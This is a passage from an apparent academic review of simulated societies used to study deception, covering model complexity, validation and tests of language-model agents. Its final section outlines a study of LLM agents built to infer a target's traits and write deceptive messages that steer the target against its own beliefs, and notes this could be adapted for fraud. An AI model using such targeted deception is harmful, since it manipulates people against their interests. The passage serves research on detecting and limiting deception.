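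But a simple model can isolate a mechanism that would be hard to see in a more complex one. In the Deceiver's Game, for example, we could trace the harm done by committed truth-tellers mostly to the investigators' wasted effort. If every agent also had beliefs, a reputation and an employer, we might see the same result without being able to explain it. Sarkadi accepts part of this reply, writing that it is understandable to study some processes in isolation and that reductionism is not bad in itself.

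Rich models are also harder to check. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) point out that the work of testing a model's sensitivity grows exponentially with the number of settings. Trying three values for each of five settings means running 243 combinations, and joining two such models raises the total to 59,049. Larooij and Törnberg also argue that full realism is neither achievable nor desirable, because every model has to leave something out.

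The dispute matters most where a detail at one level changes the result at the other, as with the share of targets who believe a lie. Researchers could find such details by adding components to a simple model one at a time and checking whether its conclusions change. A modular framework would suit this approach better than a model that includes everything from the start.

### What counts as an explanation

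A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible. McNally and Jackson's model, for instance, shows that deception can destroy cooperation and then disappear. Larooij and Törnberg call such explanations sufficient but not necessary, because other mechanisms could produce the same result. Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which neighbourhoods divide because individuals dislike living near the other group. Segregation can arise this way, but the model leaves out structural racism and red-lining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods.

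A model explains more if it also reproduces a pattern in real data, but several models can fit the same pattern. Suppose 6% of the messages on a platform are lies and every account sends equally many messages. It could be that 10% of accounts lie in 60% of their messages, or that 30% of accounts lie in 20% of theirs. Both produce the 6%, but banning a tenth of all accounts, chosen from the liars, would remove every lie in the first case and only a third of them in the second.

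Researchers could tell these two models apart by counting the lies from each account. Pattern-oriented modelling applies the same idea by testing a model against several patterns at once. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) recommends evaluation at several levels for simulations that use language models, because a match with group data does not show that the individuals behave realistically.

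An investigator needs evidence from a particular event, such as the report about the water, to identify its cause. A model of social media might show that a shop owner with two accounts could frighten a whole town, and even that most false reports begin this way, but neither result would show that this owner started this one.

The same gap affects the explanations that DAMAS would give its users. A 2026 survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describes argumentation as well suited to agent-based models because their agents often follow explicit rules. An expert could ask why an agent chose a strategy and receive the reasons for and against it. But the answer would explain the simulated shop owner's choice, and the real owner may have had different reasons. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people more willing to accept a recommendation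 even when it doesn't give the recommendation's real basis.

Sarkadi's suggestion that DAMAS could ensure "bias-free" analysis is too strong, because its users would inherit whatever biases its modellers had built in. Sarkadi warns that theories prone to bias would lead to errors, and he wants analysts to report where real evidence contradicts a model so that its makers can revise it. A model revised to fit one case needs testing on another, because its makers already knew the outcome of the first when they revised it.

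### Testing a simulated society

Calibration means choosing a model's settings so that its output matches real data. In the public goods simulation, researchers could calibrate the deceivers' skill on records of how often real lies succeed. Calibration works only if the model has roughly the right structure. However, as *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) points out, researchers can judge the structure only with particular settings. If a model fits badly, they may not know whether to change its settings or its structure. The paper proposes comparing how well successive designs can fit the data across all their allowed settings.

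Sensitivity analysis tests whether a conclusion still holds when the model's settings change. The recovery of cooperation among peer hybrids failed this test because it occurred only when agents responded to very small differences in payoff. A conclusion that passes can still be wrong if the model leaves out something important.

Out-of-sample prediction is a more demanding test, in which researchers calibrate a model on some of the data and check whether it predicts the rest. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict how a particular user would respond to a post. For deception, researchers could calibrate a model on one set of false reports and predict how far the next ones will spread.

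Such tests were uncommon in the 35 studies with language-model agents that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. In 12 studies, a main test was whether people or other language models found the results convincing. In 14, the researchers looked for familiar social patterns without measuring how well the results matched them, and in 12 they compared the results with data from people. Some studies used more than one main test. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous studies had not shown that their simulations were accurate enough for their purpose.

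Language models add further problems. A model trained on accounts of a famous hoax may repeat what happened instead of simulating it, so a match with the real case would not be evidence that the simulated mechanism is right. Researchers would have to test the model on cases that occurred after its training. Simulated people may also be too easily influenced. In one reviewed study, agents followed an early like or dislike of a comment more readily than real people did, and such agents would probably spread a false report too quickly. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes the "average persona", the tendency of language-model agents to behave too much alike. Such a population would be a poor model of lying, since a few people tell most of the lies.

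The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the situation it describes. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. They described each agent as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff, in either a paragraph or a bulleted list with the same meaning. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the description was a list. The gap was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a test on that model alone would have missed the effect.

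Ye and colleagues treat only some sensitivity as a fault. In a second simulation, agents with similar opinions interacted more with one another when the network already linked more of them together. That result helps researchers see where a conclusion applies, but they can't learn anything about society from the effect of a bulleted list.

One proposal is that researchers test a simulation more thoroughly the more they claim for it. A simulation used only to suggest hypotheses needs modest checks, a claim about why something happens needs stronger ones, and advice on policy needs the strongest. By this standard, an analyst could use an imperfect simulation to justify requesting the login records, because the records would then confirm or refute the hypothesis. A platform would need much better evidence before using the same simulation to ban accounts.

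### Does building deceivers teach deception?

A library of deceptive agents that analysts could easily use would also help deceivers. The usual defence is that people need to understand deceptive machines before they can protect themselves from them. *Deception* (2018), an early paper in this line of research, proposed having deceptive agents interact with agents that detect deception, in order to learn the risks and benefits of both.

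How well this defence works depends on what the researchers build. The deceiver in the public goods simulation is a set of payoffs, and nobody could use it to deceive a person. The software car dealer can find a misleading answer, but only after a programmer has given it the buyer's beliefs and rules of inference. Language-model deceivers need less preparation. Starace and Soule (2026), in *Intentional Deception as Controllable Capability in LLM Agents*, built a system that infers a target's characteristics and then writes deceptive responses to steer the target against its own beliefs and motivations. They built it to inform defences and tested it on other language-model agents in a text-based role-playing game. Someone who adapted the two steps to human targets could use them for fraud.

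Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should be held to stricter standards against deception than people are. He counts a statement as deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under this definition, a false message sent from one program to another in a closed simulation deceives nobody, but the same message might deceive a person who received it. This supports keeping deceptive experimental programs away from people who have not agreed to take part.

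Others can copy a published method even if the original deceiver is contained. Researchers could publish their detectors and results but withhold the prompts or code that make a deceiver effective, though this would make the work harder to check, as with the unpublished prompts in the biosphere game. For the most capable systems, giving outside reviewers controlled access would be a reasonable compromise. Researchers can publish simple population models in full with little risk. The case for building a deceiver is weakest when a simpler model would answer the same question.
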